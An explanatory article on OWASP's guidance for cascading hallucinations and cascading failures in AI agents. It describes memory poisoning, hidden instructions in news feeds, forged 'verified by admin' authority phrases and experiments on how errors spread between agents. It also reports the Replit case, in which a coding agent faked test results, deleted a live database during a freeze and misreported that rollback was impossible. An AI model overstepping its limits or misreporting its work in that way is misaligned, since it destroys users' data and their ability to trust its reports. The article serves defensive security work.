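# OWASP's guidance on cascading hallucinations and cascading failures in AI agents (T5 and ASI08)

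## What OWASP published and what the codes T5 and ASI08 mean

T5 and ASI08 are entries in two lists of security risks for AI agents. An agent here is software that uses a language model to plan steps and carry them out with tools, with limited human involvement. T5, "Cascading Hallucination Attacks", covers false information that agents store, repeat and act on. ASI08, "Cascading Failures", covers a single fault of any kind that spreads through connected agents and does increasing damage.

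Both lists come from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit community that writes free guidance on software security. Programmers know it mainly for its Top 10 of risks in web applications. Its GenAI Security Project, which covers generative AI, began in 2023 with a similar Top 10 for applications that run on large language models (LLMs). OWASP (2026) reported that the project's community had passed 30,000 members by September 2026. One branch of the project, the Agentic Security Initiative, covers agents. It began publishing in February 2025, according to *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the post that launched the newer of the two lists.

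### Agents, memory and tools

The older list, OWASP's *Agentic AI - Threats and Mitigations* (2025), opens by explaining that agents can plan, keep information in memory, and act through tools.

Suppose a company has an agent that arranges business travel, and an employee tells it she has to be in Lisbon on Tuesday. The language model plans by breaking the request into steps: find a flight, find a hotel within the company's allowance, book both, and send her the details. The agent's tools are the other programs it can call, here a flight search, a booking system and an email account. The agent books the trip and spends the money itself, while a chatbot with the same model would only suggest an itinerary for the employee to book or ignore.

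An agent can have short-term memory, which holds the request, the search results and the steps so far in the current session, and persistent memory, which remains after the session ends. For example, after the Lisbon trip the agent might save a note that the hotel allowance is €180 a night, then read it a month later when booking for a different traveller.

Now suppose the company splits the work among three agents. One plans trips, another books them, and the third checks and pays the expenses. This is a multi-agent system, in which several agents pass tasks, messages or data to one another. OWASP treats its architecture as much the same as a single agent's, except that the agents communicate and a coordinating agent may hand out the work. Unless somebody has connected the expenses agent to the company's travel policy, its only source for the allowance is the planning agent's message.

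Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible but false output. If a chatbot tells the employee that the allowance is €280, she may well know that this is wrong. But when the planning agent's model produces the same figure, that agent can write it into memory, the booking agent can reserve a room at that price, and the expenses agent can approve the bill, all without a person reading the number.

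### The two documents

*Threats and Mitigations*, the initiative's first guide, appeared in February 2025 and is about fifty pages long. The current version, 1.1, dates from December 2025, and Sotiropoulos and his co-authors call it a minor update to align the guide with the new Top 10. OWASP wrote the guide for the developers, architects, test engineers and security staff who build and defend agents. It is a threat model, a structured attempt to work out what can go wrong with a system and what to do about it. Its core is a table of seventeen threats, T1 to T17, each with a short description and some countermeasures. OWASP also sorts the threats by six questions about the system, so that readers need not work through all seventeen.

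| Question | Threats to consider if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the agent itself decide the steps towards its goal? | T6 Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation, T7 Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors, T8 Repudiation and Untraceability |
| 2. Does it rely on stored memory? | T1 Memory Poisoning, T5 Cascading Hallucination Attacks |
| 3. Does it act through tools, system commands or outside services? | T2 Tool Misuse, T3 Privilege Compromise, T4 Resource Overload, T11 Unexpected RCE (remote code execution) and Code Attacks, T16 Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse, T17 Supply Chain Compromise |
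| 4. Does it rely on authentication of users, tools or services? | T9 Identity Spoofing and Impersonation |
| 5. Does it need human engagement to work? | T10 Overwhelming Human in the Loop, T15 Human Manipulation |
| 6. Does it consist of several interacting agents? | T12 Agent Communication Poisoning, T13 Rogue Agents, T14 Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems |

T5's place in this scheme is slightly unfortunate because a reader whose agents have no persistent memory could take "stored memory" to mean only that, answer no to the second question, and skip T5. But OWASP describes false content as also growing through messages between agents, whether or not they have a long-term store.

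The second document is the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, which OWASP published, despite the year in the title, on 9 December 2025. It is a shorter list for readers who want to know where to start. The ten risks are:

- ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack: an attacker turns the agent towards the attacker's own ends
- ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation: the agent puts a legitimate tool to harmful use
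- ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse: the agent holds powers that nobody meant to give it
- ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities: a tool, model or prompt from outside carries something malicious
- ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution: the agent writes or runs unsafe code
- ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning: somebody plants false content in what the agent remembers or reads
- ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication: an outsider can forge or alter the messages between agents
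- ASI08 Cascading Failures: one fault spreads through connected agents
- ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation: people approve something harmful because they trust the agent too much
- ASI10 Rogue Agents: an agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own

In the slide deck *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) describes the list's aim as building on the initiative's existing work by focusing on the top risks, with examples and countermeasures. The list therefore draws on *Threats and Mitigations* and maps its entries to the T codes.

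Largely the same people worked on both documents. John Sotiropoulos, then at the IT company Kainos, and Ron F. Del Rosario of the software company SAP led the work on the threats, with contributors from Intuit, Palo Alto Networks, Zenity, Commerzbank and other firms. Sotiropoulos also chaired the Top 10, with Keren Katz of the security company Tenable as co-lead. In its press release, OWASP (2025) reported more than 100 contributors to the Top 10 and a review board with members from the US standards agency NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Apostol Vassilev of NIST and Vasilios Mavroudis of the Turing Institute reviewed both documents.

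The reviewers are a serious group, but largely an industry one, and several contributors work for companies that sell protection for agents. OWASP states that the project's sponsors get no special say in its governance. The content rests on expert judgement and reported cases, but ASI08 has little support from reported cases. In their launch post, Sotiropoulos and his co-authors insist that the ten risks are not theoretical, and they attach a named case to six of them. One is EchoLeak, in which a hidden prompt made Microsoft's Copilot leak data. They name no case for the other four, which include ASI08.

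Neither document is binding, and neither is a standard against which an auditor could certify a product. OWASP offers *Threats and Mitigations* for "general informational purposes only", under a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it. Security vendors sometimes make the guidance sound like a standard. Adversa AI's guide to ASI08, *Cascading failures in agentic AI*, uses the phrase "OWASP-compliant risk management", which has no fixed meaning because there is nothing to comply with. OWASP added a little to the confusion by launching the Top 10 together with an Agentic Adoption Challenge that offers participants "recognition, certification". The challenge encourages organisations to use the list but doesn't make it a standard. OWASP's *Resources Library* now also includes an Agent Control Standard, on how to make agents inspectable and traceable, but this is a separate publication from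 2026.

According to Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, Microsoft refers to OWASP's *Threats and Mitigations* in its work on how agents fail, and products from Microsoft and Amazon Web Services cite or embed it.

Neither document seems to have changed since December 2025. On 2 December 2026, OWASP (2025) was still distributing the original edition of the Top 10, on a page that also carried resources from November 2026. OWASP was still distributing version 1.1 of *Threats and Mitigations* in April 2026, and there is no sign of a later one. Version 1.1 is inconsistent about the supply chain. OWASP explains in one passage that it has introduced no new threat for the supply chain because its LLM list already covers the subject, but a few pages later it lists T17, Supply Chain Compromise.

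### T5 and ASI08 side by side

OWASP gives two slightly different definitions of T5. In the introduction to its threat model, a cascading hallucination begins when an agent generates inaccurate information, with or without an attacker, and memory, tool use or exchanges with other agents then reinforce it. In OWASP's example, an agent mistakes a suspicious financial transaction for a legitimate one, and other agents then validate the error and act on it. The table of threats defines T5 as a class of attacks that exploit models' tendency to generate plausible falsehoods, and an attacker starts all four of the accompanying scenarios. In one, the attacker feeds false exchange rates to agents that negotiate currency deals.

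In that last case, the model doesn't seem to have hallucinated anything. It has passed on a number that somebody planted, which looks very much like T1 (an attacker puts false data into an agent's memory) or T12 (an attacker puts false information into the messages between agents). The broader definition, which covers accidents as well as attacks, is more useful, because the travel agent that reads an allowance of €280 from its memory will book the same hotel whether its own model made the figure up or a fraudster wrote it there.

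Sotiropoulos summarises ASI08 as a single fault or malicious event that propagates across interlinked agents, whose chained actions amplify the harm. Adversa AI quotes a fuller wording from OWASP, in which the entry concerns "the propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin". The fault may spread across agents, sessions or workflows, and the spread has to cause measurable fan-out (one output reaching many downstream agents or tasks) or harm to the wider system beyond the original breach. The first fault can be nearly anything. Snyk's *Cascading Failures*, a training course from another security company, lists a hallucinated decision, a poisoned memory entry, a malicious prompt and a corrupted response from a tool.

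| | T5 Cascading Hallucination Attacks | ASI08 Cascading Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | False content | The spread of a fault |
| Starting point | A plausible falsehood, from the model or from an attacker | Any fault, including a hallucination |
| What makes it grow | Memory, tool use and messages reinforce the claim | Agents act on one another's outputs without a check |
| Number of agents | One is enough | Normally several |
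| Typical harm | Decisions that rest on a false claim | Damage well beyond the place where the fault began |

The travel system can produce either T5 or ASI08 without the other. If the planning agent's model invents the €280 allowance, reviews its own work, finds the hotel within the allowance, and books a single overpriced room, that is T5 on a small scale. The agent has confirmed its own error, but nothing has spread. ASI08 can occur without any false claim if a bug makes the planning agent submit every request twenty times. Each message is accurate and the allowance is correct, but the booking agent still buys twenty tickets, and the expenses agent pays for them.

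Both codes often apply to the same incident. Sotiropoulos illustrates ASI08 with a detection agent that mistakes harmless network traffic for a coordinated attack. Other defence agents accept the alert and begin to isolate networks and shut down services, causing an outage at the company. Sotiropoulos allows that the alert may be a hallucination or may have been planted by an attacker. The alert belongs under T5 because it is a false claim that other agents treat as established, and the chain of shutdowns belongs under ASI08.

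This overlap explains half of the mapping between the documents. According to Adversa AI, OWASP maps ASI08 to two of the seventeen threats, T5 and T8. T8, Repudiation and Untraceability, covers agents whose actions nobody can trace afterwards, because the logs are missing or too thin or because the agents' decision-making is opaque. T8 is not about false content, and poor records do not start a cascade, but they make it hard to find the source and stop it. Suppose the company's finance department notices after three months that hotel bills have gone up. If the agents kept no record of where the €280 came from, the staff cannot tell which agent produced it, which other bookings relied on it, or whether a copy remains in some agent's memory. They may correct the expenses agent and see the figure come back the following week.

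### What T5 adds to "Misinformation"

OWASP addressed hallucination before it turned to agents. The 2025 edition of its Top 10 for LLM applications covers it under LLM09 Misinformation. Sotiropoulos summarises this entry as false but credible outputs that mislead users and can lead to security breaches, reputational damage and legal liability. In that entry, the harm occurs when a person trusts the output too much.

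In T5, the next reader of a false output may be a program. OWASP describes the threat as an extension of LLM09 and distinguishes two settings. A single agent can reinforce its own false output when it reflects on its work, criticises it, or recalls it from memory. In a multi-agent system, agents can reinforce one another's false output through communication loops. OWASP adds that false content can also distort an agent's choice of tools, causing it to take a wrong action.

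The practical difference is who can notice the error. Advising users to check what a chatbot tells them is a reasonable response to LLM09, but it does little for the travel company, whose employees see a hotel confirmation but never the allowance it was based on.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the LLM list on 3 August 2026, with updated rankings and a mapping to the agentic Top 10. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists misinformation seventh, which makes it LLM07. Excessive agency, the risk of giving a model more power to act than its task requires, rose from sixth to third. *Threats and Mitigations* still uses the 2025 numbers, so a reader who looks up T5's reference to "LLM09" in the current edition will find vector and embedding weaknesses, an entry about the databases from which models retrieve text.

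## How a false output is stored, repeated and believed

T5, as OWASP describes it, needs a false output to come back into the system as an input.

### Inside one agent

Reflection and self-critique are meant to catch errors. In reflection, an agent reviews its actions and their results before it plans the next step. In self-critique, it checks its own reasoning or output for mistakes. But the same model usually does the reviewing, and it has the same information unless the agent looks something up.

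Suppose the travel agent with the invented €280 allowance (the real limit is €180) picks a room at €265 and reviews its choice. It compares €265 with €280, finds no problem, and adds a line to the plan confirming that the booking complies with company policy. The €280 figure now looks better supported than it did before the review.

The error returns in later sessions when the agent recalls it from memory, and nothing distinguishes the saved note "hotel allowance: €280" from a figure copied from the travel policy. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) uses the term "memorization hallucinations" for cases where an agent assumes its memory is accurate without checking it. The term covers outdated and muddled memories as well as invented ones.

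Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a less direct way for an error to persist. Many agents store records of their past work along with general rules drawn from it. A faulty rule influences how the agent does its next task, the agent stores a record of that task, and it later draws a new rule from the record. The new rule can contain the old error even if someone has deleted the old rule. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. Their direct evidence is a set of associations between earlier and later rules, which is consistent with this mechanism but doesn't prove it.

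OWASP expects such errors to compound. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, tracked the effects of one error over time. They built 144 conversations of 15 turns each, and at turn 3 they gave the system either a correct reply or a near-identical reply with one false statement. The false statement could reach later turns if the system saved it in memory or if the simulated user based the next question on it. Xiao and colleagues switched these two routes on and off separately, which gave four versions of every conversation, and followed each for twelve more turns.

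The error faded over later turns. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the share of replies containing it was 58 percentage points higher than in the clean version on the next turn, but only 4 points higher on the twelfth. In a second small model, the difference fell from 64 points to 7. The combined effect of the two routes was mostly equal to or smaller than the sum of their separate effects, so they did not reinforce each other.

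However, the error lasted longer in memory than in the replies, and a direct question about the fact could still produce it after it had disappeared from ordinary conversation. The type of memory also made a large difference. The error gradually disappeared from a system that rewrote its memory after every turn, but remained in one that stored each turn as a separate entry.

These were chats with small models, and the later questions were not always about the false fact. A travel agent looks up the allowance whenever it books a hotel, so it is closer to a model facing the direct question. *MemDoctor* (2026) tested that situation with an agent built on a 30-billion-parameter model. Wrong values in the agent's memory raised its failure rate by 43 percentage points, and it cited the altered entry in 97% of its wrong answers. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the wrong values were still there.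 The two studies support T5's claim about persistence, but they give much less support to the idea that a false entry grows worse by itself.

### From one agent to the next

OWASP gives its example of the misread financial transaction only one sentence, but the steps are easy to fill in.

Suppose a company pays its suppliers through three agents. The screening agent processes a €40,000 payment to an account that the supplier has never used. Its model outputs a guess that the supplier has changed banks, and the agent labels the payment legitimate. A second agent checks that every payment has an invoice and a clearance from screening. This one has both, so the second agent validates it and a third agent sends the money, neither having checked the new account.

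The first agent's message may also have left out its uncertainty. The model could have rated a change of bank as just the most likely of several explanations, but the second agent receives only the word "legitimate".

The error then returns to the screening agent. The payment agent records a completed transfer, and the next time the account appears, the screening agent finds an earlier payment that passed every check, so the account no longer looks unusual. This is what OWASP means by a communication loop. All three agents have now approved the account based on one guess, and the second payment will face less scrutiny than the first.

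OWASP's four attack scenarios for T5 are just as short:

- **Sales:** the attacker slips false product details into a sales agent's responses. They build up in its long-term memory and logs, and later answers get progressively worse.
- **Invented API calls:** the attacker puts non-existent API endpoints (addresses at which one program accepts requests from another) into the agent's context. The agent calls them and leaks data.
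- **Medical guidance:** the attacker plants a false treatment guideline, on which the agent's later errors build until its recommendations endanger patients.
- **Exchange rates:** the attacker's false rates lead agents to trade at unrealistic prices, which loses money and unsettles the market.

The falsehood grows in the sales and medical scenarios, while in the other two the agent acts on it, which can do damage the first time. OWASP doesn't explain how a call to a nonexistent address would leak anything. Presumably the attacker registers the invented address and collects whatever the agent sends there.

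In another example, from OWASP's threat model for a smart home, language-model agents manage the security cameras. One agent hallucinates a security policy and tells other devices that failed attempts to get in are low risk. The devices then stop treating such attempts as a warning, and security fails across the house. No attacker causes this failure, though a burglar could benefit from it.

### Attack or accident?

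The smart home and misread payment cases both fit OWASP's broader definition of T5, which allows for errors without an attacker, though they don't fit the name "Cascading Hallucination Attacks" very well.

The word "attack" in T5's name makes sense because threat modelling examines a system from an adversary's point of view, and an adversary can exploit a model's tendency to produce plausible falsehoods. Someone who plants one false guideline may cause many false recommendations. The word is also useful because it prompts a security team to ask who can write to the agent's memory.

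That question is a poor one for the €280 allowance, because the agent that wrote the figure was allowed to write to its memory. A team that searches for an intruder will find none and may close the case. OWASP's later work on memory also tends to focus on attacks. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, the co-lead of ASI06, the entry on memory poisoning, asks what happens when an agent carries untrusted input forward. OWASP has also produced software for ASI06 that screens every read and write between an agent and its memory. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, its five core detection categories cover tampering with fixed entries, signs of prompt injection (hidden instructions to the model), leaked secrets and personal data, changes to protected entries, and unusual sizes. These categories are reasonable for a tool against poisoning, but "hotel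 allowance: €280" would pass all five because none of them compares an entry with the facts.

The same difficulty affects how OWASP classifies its best-known real case. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit that writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), a copy of a report by The Register, gives Lemkin's account of the order of events. The agent first covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and misreported the results of a software test. It then deleted his live database. Finally, it incorrectly told him that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier version.

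Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the deletion happened during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. Lemkin recovered the data himself. He told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's account if he had known better how often AI makes false statements.

*Threats and Mitigations* files this incident under T17, Supply Chain Compromise. OWASP defines that threat as an adversary's compromise of upstream components, such as a plugin or a framework update, but neither news report mentions an adversary or a compromised component. OWASP attributes the incident to poor separation between test and production systems, tools that ran without a sandbox (an isolated environment), and prompts that the system executed without validation. These faults in how Replit set up the agent are the most useful part of the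 entry, but the heading would lead readers to look for a malicious update. OWASP also says the agent faked test results to hide the deletion, whereas The Register reports that the false results came first.

On the day OWASP released this version, Sotiropoulos and colleagues cited the same incident under ASI10, Rogue Agents, as a case of "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". This heading highlights the ignored freeze and the cover-up, which the supply-chain label obscures. But it also suggests that the agent had a purpose of its own, and the evidence for that is thin. Much of it is the agent's replies to Lemkin's questions, including its statement that it had panicked, and the same model was wrong about the rollback.

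T5 would fit part of the incident. Fake data and false test results hid the state of the software from the person relying on them, and the claim about the rollback could have led Lemkin to lose data that he was able to recover. But there is no sign that the agent stored a false claim and acted on it in later sessions, or that other agents adopted one. T5 also does little to explain why a coding agent could delete a live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by separating development databases from production ones automatically, improving the rollback system and starting work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes would limit the damage whether the agent was deceptive, confused or under attack, which is a good reason not to spend too long deciding how to classify the failure.

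### Playbook 2, applied to one false entry

OWASP's controls for stored knowledge are in Playbook 2, "Preventing Memory Poisoning & AI Knowledge Corruption", which covers both T1 and T5. It lists about twenty measures in three groups: proactive, reactive and detective. These groups don't follow the order of events in the life of a memory entry. Version control, for instance, is in the last group, but it has to be running before the first entry is saved. Following the €280 allowance from the moment the planning agent tries to save it makes the measures easier to understand.

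Before the agent saves the entry, an automated scan checks it for anomalies. If the memory already holds an allowance of €180, a jump to €280 may stand out. If this is the first allowance on record, the scan has no earlier figure to compare it with. OWASP also recommends cryptographic validation of long-term data. This can show that nobody has altered an entry since the agent saved it, but an entry that was false when saved will still pass if nobody has altered it.

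Source attribution is more promising. OWASP wants every memory update to carry a record of where it came from, and only trusted sources to write entries that persist. An accurate record for the €280 would list the planning agent's model as the source and cite no document, and the system could refuse to save the entry for that reason alone. For this to work, the software around the model has to fill in the source, because a model that can invent an allowance can also invent a reference to section 4 of the travel policy.

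Next, OWASP calls for validation by other agents or by something external, and for "probabilistic truth-checking" against trusted sources. It doesn't define that term, which most naturally means estimating how likely a claim is to be true and accepting it above some threshold. OWASP supplies neither the trusted source nor the threshold. The company could check the allowance against its travel policy, but then the agent could read the policy each time instead of storing the figure. For a note that a certain traveller dislikes early flights, there may be no document to check. Asking the booking agent to confirm the €280 adds little if it runs on the same model and has never been given the policy.

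A stricter threshold catches more false entries but leaves more entries to review. Suppose the company's agents propose 1,000 entries a day, 20 of them false, and the check stops 90% of the false entries and 5% of the true ones. It stops 18 false entries and 49 true ones, and two false entries get through. A person or another system then has to sort the true from the false among the 67 stopped entries every day.

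OWASP acknowledges in its table of threats that secondary validation will face the same scaling constraints as human review. For human review, it recommends automating low-risk decisions and reserving people's attention for high-risk anomalies. A hotel allowance would be unlikely to count as high risk, even though every later booking depends on it.

Suppose the €280 figure is stored with the label "unverified" and a booking agent later retrieves it. Playbook 2 limits how far knowledge from unverified sources may spread and says that agents should not base decisions on low-trust inputs. The agent could then display the figure but not spend money based on it. Session isolation would keep the entry out of the next traveller's session, and a retention limit would eventually delete it. These measures work even if nobody knows the entry is false, which makes them more robust than checking whether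 entries are true, but they also make memory less useful.

*MemDoctor* offers some evidence for giving agents access to a second source. Wrong values in memory raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 points when other records or stored images still supported the right answer. This is a reason for the travel company to connect the expenses agent to the policy itself, even if the planning agent's memory is unchanged.

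When the finance department asks about the hotel bills, staff can use provenance (a record of where information came from and how it changed) to trace the €280 figure to the planning agent's model and find the notes and decisions that relied on it. Version control shows the date the figure appeared and what it replaced.

To find the error sooner, OWASP suggests rechecking stored entries for truth and flagging memory that changes unusually often. Rechecking helps if the trusted source has improved since the first check. Flagging frequent changes is meant to catch manipulation, and it would miss the allowance because the agent wrote it once and did not change it.

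Rollback restores the memory to an earlier validated state. It also removes any true entries the agents have saved since, unless staff can pick out the false one, and it does not get the hotel money back. Xiao and colleagues tested repairs by restoring the memory, the dialogue or both to their state in the clean version of the conversation, shortly after planting the false statement. They then asked direct questions about the fact. Restoring the dialogue alone removed 27.5% of the remaining error, restoring the memory alone removed 70.2%, and restoring both removed 98.3%. Playbook 2 covers restoring the memory but does not mention the conversation or the plans already under way. The experiment was also easier than a real repair, because the researchers had a copy they knew was clean. The travel company would have to work out which of its snapshots predates the error.

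Removing the false figure from memory still leaves the records of what the agents did while they relied on it. Wang and colleagues therefore tried an agent that keeps records of its past tasks and their outcomes, but works out fresh guidance from them for each task and discards it afterwards. In four comparisons, covering two models on simulated household tasks and online shopping, discarding the guidance gave success rates between 3.3 and 28 percentage points higher than storing it. The gains may have causes other than fewer inherited errors, such as guidance that suits the task better. An agent using this method could also still pick up the error from its records. The travel agent would no longer have a note giving the allowance as €280, but it would still have three months of approved bookings at about that price.

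## How one fault spreads through connected agents

Diana Henderson and Neeraj Nagpal explain OWASP's reasoning about ASI08 in *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, an autumn 2025 public draft of the entry.

### Why agents differ from ordinary software

Cascades are an old problem in computing. Google's chapter *Addressing Cascading Failures*, which Henderson and Nagpal cite, defines a cascading failure as one that grows over time through positive feedback. For example, when one copy of a service fails under heavy load, the remaining copies take over its share and become more likely to fail too.

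Henderson and Nagpal see three differences with agents. One is that agents pass decisions to each other without a person validating each step, though ordinary programs do this too. The bigger difference is that an agent working from a false figure returns a well-formed answer, while an overloaded server usually returns an error or nothing, which is easy to detect. Adversa AI gives the example of a price of 1000 that should have been 100.00. Both are valid numbers, so a format check accepts either.

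Another difference is that faulty plans can outlast the bad data. An agent may save a partial plan or a goal based on a false figure and keep acting on it after someone corrects the figure. Traditional systems can also have lasting faults. An overloaded service can stay down after the original surge ends because its clients keep retrying, and a wrong entry in an ordinary database survives a restart. Snyk therefore overstates the difference when it calls this the main contrast with traditional systems and says that rolling back their infrastructure also rolls back the bad state. But a leftover sentence in an agent's plan is probably harder to find than a queue of retries.

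Finally, agents can connect to new tools and other agents while running, which creates links that no designer mapped. Suppose the travel agent finds a rail-booking agent on its own and sends it the false €280 allowance. Staff who later correct the hotel bookings would not know that the rail agent has the figure too. Ordinary services also find one another at run time, but programmers have usually decided in advance which ones a program may call.

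### The routes of spread

The draft and the vendors' summaries of the final entry describe these routes:

- From planner to executor: the component that decides the steps produces a faulty plan, and the component that carries them out does so without checking it.
- Corrupted memory: in the draft's factory scenario, an attacker's instructions enter a quality-control agent's memory through inspection reports. The agent then passes defective goods and rejects sound ones, and the stock and scheduling agents plan around its results.
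- Messages between agents: an agent hallucinates an instruction and tells a maintenance agent to restart services that were working. Other agents respond to the misleading status reports and widen the outage.
- Inherited privileges: a corrupted planning agent includes unauthorised access rights in its plans for a company's cloud servers. A security agent with the power to grant such rights applies them.
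- Automatic deployment: an orchestrator, the program that coordinates the agents, pushes a tainted release to all of them. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08*, a vendor's summary, includes this route.
- Feedback loops: agents rely on each other's outputs. In an invented example from Adversa AI, one agent raises prices when stock is low and another orders less stock when prices are high. A small miscount starts the loop, and after ten rounds the price has gone from $100 to $298.
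- Weakening oversight: after a long run without trouble, staff approve changes in bulk or stop reviewing them.

A fault can spread through a combination of routes. In Snyk's training scenario, a bug makes busy servers appear to be running at 3% to 8% of capacity when they are really at 30% to 80%. A planning agent proposes cutting the number of servers. The company automatically approves any "low-risk efficiency optimization", so nobody reads the plan, and a deployment agent carries it out. The monitoring agent then reports fewer alerts, because the system is dropping requests before they reach the services that would have raised the alerts. The planning agent records the cut as a success and proposes more cuts.

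### Refunds and trades

Henderson and Nagpal illustrate the planner-executor route with a planner that hallucinates "Finance approved mass refunds" and tells the executor to process thousands of them. They don't describe the steps, which might go as follows.

A shop's planning agent reads complaints about late deliveries and has to propose a response. Its model produces a plan that opens with the sentence about Finance, then lists all 6,000 customers who ordered that week. The executor has access to the payment system because it issues refunds. It checks that each order exists, that the customer paid, and that the shop has not already refunded the money. All 6,000 orders pass, so the shop refunds €50 for each, €300,000 in total.

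None of those checks covers the approval. The planner is allowed to request refunds, and the executor treats the request as proof that the refunds are justified. Snyk's own scenario includes the same mistake, which it describes as treating delegation as authorisation.

Other agents then act on the refunds. An email agent tells 6,000 customers that their money is on its way, and a bookkeeping agent records the payments together with the approval mentioned in the plan. An auditor who checks the books a month later will see a record that Finance approved the refunds.

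In the draft's trading scenario, an attacker hides instructions in a financial news feed. A market analysis agent reads the feed and reports false market sentiment. In response, a risk agent adjusts its models and raises the limits on how much the firm may hold. A third agent approves larger trades, and a fourth executes them. Compliance monitoring finds no violation because every agent is operating within the adjusted limits.

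Suppose the original limit was €10 million, the risk agent raised it to €30 million, and the firm bought €25 million of one company's shares. The compliance software compares €25 million with €30 million and reports nothing. It works correctly, but one of the agents it is supposed to constrain can change the limit it checks against. A second compliance agent that reads the same limit would not help.

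Adversa AI gives almost the same example, except that there is no attacker and the market analysis agent hallucinates. The two versions are the same from the risk agent onwards, which is a good argument for a category that covers how a fault spreads separately from what caused it.

According to SC Media, the symptoms in OWASP's final entry include rapid propagation, spread between tenants (separate customers on the same system) and feedback. SecureFlag, a security training company, lists fast fan-out, repeated identical intents, looping between agents and rapid spread across systems. The refund case would show at least two of these, since thousands of requests with the same justification would arrive within minutes, but a genuine product recall would look much the same. The trading case might show none of them, because each of the four agents does its normal job once.

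### The boundary with other risks

A cascade can begin with a poisoned memory, a forged message or a compromised tool, and each of these has its own entry in the Top 10. While OWASP was drafting the list, a reviewer raised this overlap on GitHub (in pull request 720, a proposed change open to public comment), asking whether persistence belonged under memory poisoning and tool discovery under supply chain. Another contributor noted that cascades can begin without an attacker.

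Henderson and Nagpal's updated text is consistent with both comments. It ties persistence to the plans that remain after someone fixes the data, and it allows for a cascade through new links "even when no outside component was originally compromised". Of the 487 publicly disclosed events in *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), 92 were safety failures with no adversary, and 87 of those did real harm. Not all of these failures are cascades, and the collection cannot show how often agents fail.

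OWASP focuses on how a fault spreads rather than where it starts. Snyk's practical rule follows from this focus. ASI08 applies once a defect spreads, while a problem limited to one compromised agent or input belongs under another category.

This works well if an incident can have two codes. In the trading case, the hidden instructions belong under ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, which suggests filtering the news feed. The chain of decisions belongs under ASI08, which suggests stopping the risk agent from raising limits by itself. But if a form allows only one code, the rule doesn't determine which one to use, because every cascade also has an origin. In practice, multiple codes are normal. Kumar and colleagues gave 964 codes from the Top 10 to 451 records, and 350 records received more than one.

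The rule also counts spread across sessions, so one agent that reuses a poisoned note for months could fall under both ASI08 and ASI06 (Memory and Context Poisoning), even though no other agent is involved. The rule does not specify how many agents or tasks a fault has to reach to count as "measurable fan-out".

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) turns the codes into rules for auditing logs. The rules for ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, and for ASI08 both start from a message between two agents. For ASI07, the auditor traces the message backwards to check whether the sender's earlier steps produced it, and for ASI08, forwards to check whether the same faulty content affects more than one agent. A forged message that three agents act on would be flagged under both rules. The ASI08 rule would miss Adversa AI's price spiral, though, because the faulty content changes at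 each step. A wrong stock count leads to a high price, which leads to a small order.

AIVSS, OWASP's separate project for scoring agent risks, ranks cascading failures as the third most severe of ten risks in version 0.8, behind tool misuse and access control violations. The ranking reflects expert assessment, not a count of incidents.

### Evidence from experiments

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the mechanism most directly in *From Spark to Fire*. They planted one false statement in the standing instructions of the first agent in a multi-agent system and counted how many agents came to rely on it. The statement was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They used six common multi-agent frameworks. Two pass work along a chain, two let all the agents share messages, and two have a central agent that directs the others. In five of the six, every agent eventually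 came to rely on the false statement, and giving some agents a reviewing role did not reliably prevent this.

This made it easier for the error to spread, since models tend to treat standing instructions as authoritative. In a second experiment, the researchers inserted a false claim as an ordinary message and checked whether it affected the final result. A plain claim rarely did, although with one framework it affected 46.7% of runs on logic and calculation tasks. When they added phrases such as "per company policy" or "verified by admin", the rate rose to 85–100% in five frameworks and 32–52% in the sixth, CrewAI.

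That finding makes the refund example more plausible. The false claim "Finance approved mass refunds" includes its own authorisation, much like the versions that succeeded. A plan that only proposed refunding everyone might have been less likely to go through.

How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In the two frameworks with a central agent, an error planted in that agent infected the whole system, while one planted in a worker infected 15.9% of the system in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph.

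Xie and colleagues also fitted a model similar to those used for epidemics. An error should grow at first if βρ(A) > δ, where β is the chance that an agent adopts the error from another agent in one round and δ is the rate at which agents drop it. ρ(A), the spectral radius of the matrix of message links, measures how strongly those links feed back into one another. In the best-fitting version, β was between 0.37 and 0.92, depending on the layout. δ was never above 0.025, so agents that had adopted the error almost never dropped it.

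In the chat experiments by Xiao and colleagues, by contrast, a false statement mostly faded from the replies within twelve turns. This is probably because a conversation can change subject, while agents on a shared task keep building on the same premise. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is only a rough guide. In a chain where no messages go back, ρ(A) is zero, so the formula predicts no growth however reliably each agent passes the error to the next.

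Their claim that late corrections are harder has weaker support. They measured how much contaminated material had built up before a correction, which was 1.0 round for a correction at step 2 and 3.9 rounds at step 6. An error naturally leaves more behind when it has had longer to spread, and these figures don't measure whether the agents then resisted the correction.

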